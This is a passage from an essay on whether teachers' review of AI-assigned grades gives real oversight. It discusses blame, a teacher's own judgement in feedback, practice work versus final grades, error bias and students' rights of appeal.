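*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same risk for a nurse who must check a medical chatbot's advice and takes the blame for missing a dangerous recommendation. In a school, a parent might find that the AI never saw the last page of an essay, and the principal might reply that the teacher approved the grade.

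Blaming the teacher is sometimes fair. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests asking whether the person could realistically have acted differently and whether she understood the situation well enough. A teacher who had a free afternoon to review 30 essays but approved them all unread could have done better. If her school gave her two hours for 150 essays, or the software did not show her that a page was missing, others bear most of the responsibility. People in this position may also feel less responsible. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash.

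Elish's argument applies to schools only if teachers take the blame for errors they had little chance of preventing. Operators of automated systems do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and blame fell on the manufacturer instead of the technicians. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had months to trace it to the software before the public heard about it. Grading errors also tend to come to light slowly and without publicity, which may give a school time to find the cause.

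Green is more concerned with decisions made before anything goes wrong. He argues that officials use the promise of human oversight to justify systems they would not trust to work alone. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Because the chief and the vendors chose the system, Green holds them more responsible than the officers. He thinks promising human oversight would weaken leaders' accountability even if the oversight worked.

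This argument applies to a school if the promise of teacher review persuades it to buy a tool without testing it properly. But that makes nominal review worse than none only if the school would be more careful without it. The school might instead release the AI's grades unchecked. Swanson's tool released grades this way until he removed automatic return, a feature he writes had been easy to justify.

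Green does not recommend removing human oversight. He wants government agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they use it, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. A school district could do something similar by publishing its tool's results on blind-marked work, along with how many planted errors teachers caught and how much time they had. Teachers would still review grades, but the district would be accountable for the tool and for their workload.

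Researchers could test the argument by showing school leaders the same accuracy figures for a grading tool and telling only half the leaders that teachers will review its marks. If both groups demanded equally thorough testing, the promise of review would not be falsely reassuring them. Records of how schools respond to grading errors would show whether they blame the teacher or fix the tool.

### A judgement of the teacher's own

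Swanson was troubled that the comment his student thanked him for looked like his own judgement when he had not made one. He had no complaint about the comment's accuracy, so if it is wrong for a student to receive such a comment, a better AI would not fix the problem.

The Brazilian educationalist Luckesi offers a basis for this view in assessment theory. As Lopes and colleagues summarise him, assessment is a "pedagogical act" tied to decisions about teaching and learning, not merely an instrument for measuring results. Measuring how well a student writes can be left to a machine, but deciding what he should work on next, and telling him so, is part of teaching him. A teacher who approves a comment without reading the student's essay has not done that part, even if the comment is good. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, makes the more practical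 argument that students come to university partly for their instructors' expertise, and that feedback is one of the main ways they get it applied to their own work.

On this view, a high acceptance rate is fine as long as teachers aren't rubber-stamping the AI's proposals. A teacher who reads the essay, forms an opinion and agrees with the AI's grade of 12 has given the student her own judgement, even though the grade stays the same.

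One objection is that schools already use marks that involve no personal judgement. Machines score multiple-choice tests, and exam boards give scripts to examiners who have never met the candidates. A defender of review could reply that the teacher exercised her judgement when she wrote the answer key, and that an examiner still reads the script. But a teacher also exercises judgement when she writes a detailed rubric for an AI, so the defender has to explain why she should review the finished essay as well. The best answer is probably that an essay, unlike a multiple-choice answer, can be good or bad in ways she did not foresee when she wrote the rubric.

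Another objection is that the student in Swanson's story was misled, and that labeling the comment as AI-written would have been enough. The label would have corrected his false belief, and he would not have thanked his teacher for the comment. But it would not have given him his teacher's opinion, if he was entitled to one.

Accuracy studies cannot settle this dispute, but other evidence could weaken the claim. If students knew that an AI had written some of their comments, yet learned as much from them and felt no less noticed by their teachers, it would be hard to say what they had lost. Their reactions would not settle the question, since people can be content with less than they are owed. Copeland points to research in which students often distrusted AI grading, but that distrust may reflect doubts about accuracy more than a wish for the teacher's own view.

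### Practice work and final grades

Teachers may reasonably apply different standards to practice work and final grades. Without AI, Swanson would have marked his 450 ungraded assignments credit or no credit, and students who had misunderstood something would not have found out. An unreviewed comment on a practice exercise may be better than no comment, especially if it arrives while the student can still try again. A student who gets a wrong comment may lose an evening's work, but one who gets a wrong final grade can lose a place on a course and may have no second attempt.

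However, the assignments that most need accurate grades are not always the ones that most need the teacher's attention. Swanson's student redid his work because he thought his teacher had encouraged him, and most encouragement happens on everyday assignments. A final exam needs an accurate mark, but a stranger can provide it. A school that automated all its practice feedback and kept teachers only for final grades might get accurate results and still lose much of what Copeland wants to protect.

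Errors in low-stakes marks can also affect a final grade. Suppose the grade is the average of ten homework marks out of 20. If each mark is typically off by 2 in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the average is typically off by 2 ÷ √10, or about 0.6. But if the AI adds 0.68 to every mark, the average is 0.68 too high however many assignments there are. A school that leaves homework unreviewed should therefore check the tool for bias if the marks count toward a final grade.

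Teachers can use the direction of the AI's errors to decide which final grades most need review. AlGhamdi cites research on a handwritten thermodynamics exam at ETH Zürich. When the AI identified a student as passing, it was right about 95 percent of the time, but it identified only about half of the students who had passed. With a tool like that, a teacher could accept most passes and read every fail. With AlGhamdi's generous tool, the passes just above the boundary needed more attention, so a review rule that suits one tool could direct teachers to the wrong students with another.

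This approach would be mistaken if errors in practice work had lasting effects, for example if students given wrong comments repeated the mistake in the final exam. It would also be mistaken if teachers who stopped reading practice work became worse at judging final work because they no longer knew what their students found difficult.

### Someone who can answer for the grade

Even if a teacher's review catches few errors, it gives students someone to question about their grades. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, called this *answerability*. She warned that when many people contribute to a computer system, it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible. In AI grading, one company may build the model, another may build the grading software, and a district may choose the software. A student with a low mark can't usefully complain to all three, but he can ask the teacher who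 reviewed it.

A teacher who signs off on a grade may still be unable to explain it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a guide to the ethics of crisis technology, distinguishes between having someone to blame, someone who can explain a decision, and someone in a position to prevent harm. If the teacher approves a grade unread, the school has someone to blame but not someone who can explain the grade, and her answerability becomes the crumple zone that Elish describes.

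A student can have a right of appeal even if nobody reviewed the original grade. AlGhamdi sent each student a grade report and a scan of the exam paper at least five working days before grades became final. Any student whose paper the AI had marked could ask for a full human regrade without giving a reason. AlGhamdi also examined every grade report before recording the grade. He had marked 35 of the papers for the study, but he describes only spot checks of the other 25. For some of those 25 students, an appeal may have been the only way to make sure a person read their answers.

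AI may even make students more willing to appeal. Swanson finds that students readily tell him that the AI got something wrong, but would not tell him to his face that he had made a mistake. He and an administrator at his school agreed that he should regrade any contested work by hand. If he has already approved the mark, though, he may be inclined to defend it, so a colleague who marks the work blind would judge it more fairly.

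Green objects that a right to human review puts the burden on people already harmed by a decision, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right. In a school, confident students and those with persistent parents would probably appeal most often.

A school could test whether approving grades makes teachers answerable for them by asking teachers, a week later, to explain some of the grades they approved, using the essay but not the AI's comment. If they did no better than colleagues who had never reviewed those essays, approval would have added little beyond a teacher's name. If appeals also worked just as well where nobody had reviewed the grades beforehand, the need for teachers to be answerable would be a reason to give every student a named teacher and a blind regrade on request, but not to have a teacher approve every grade.
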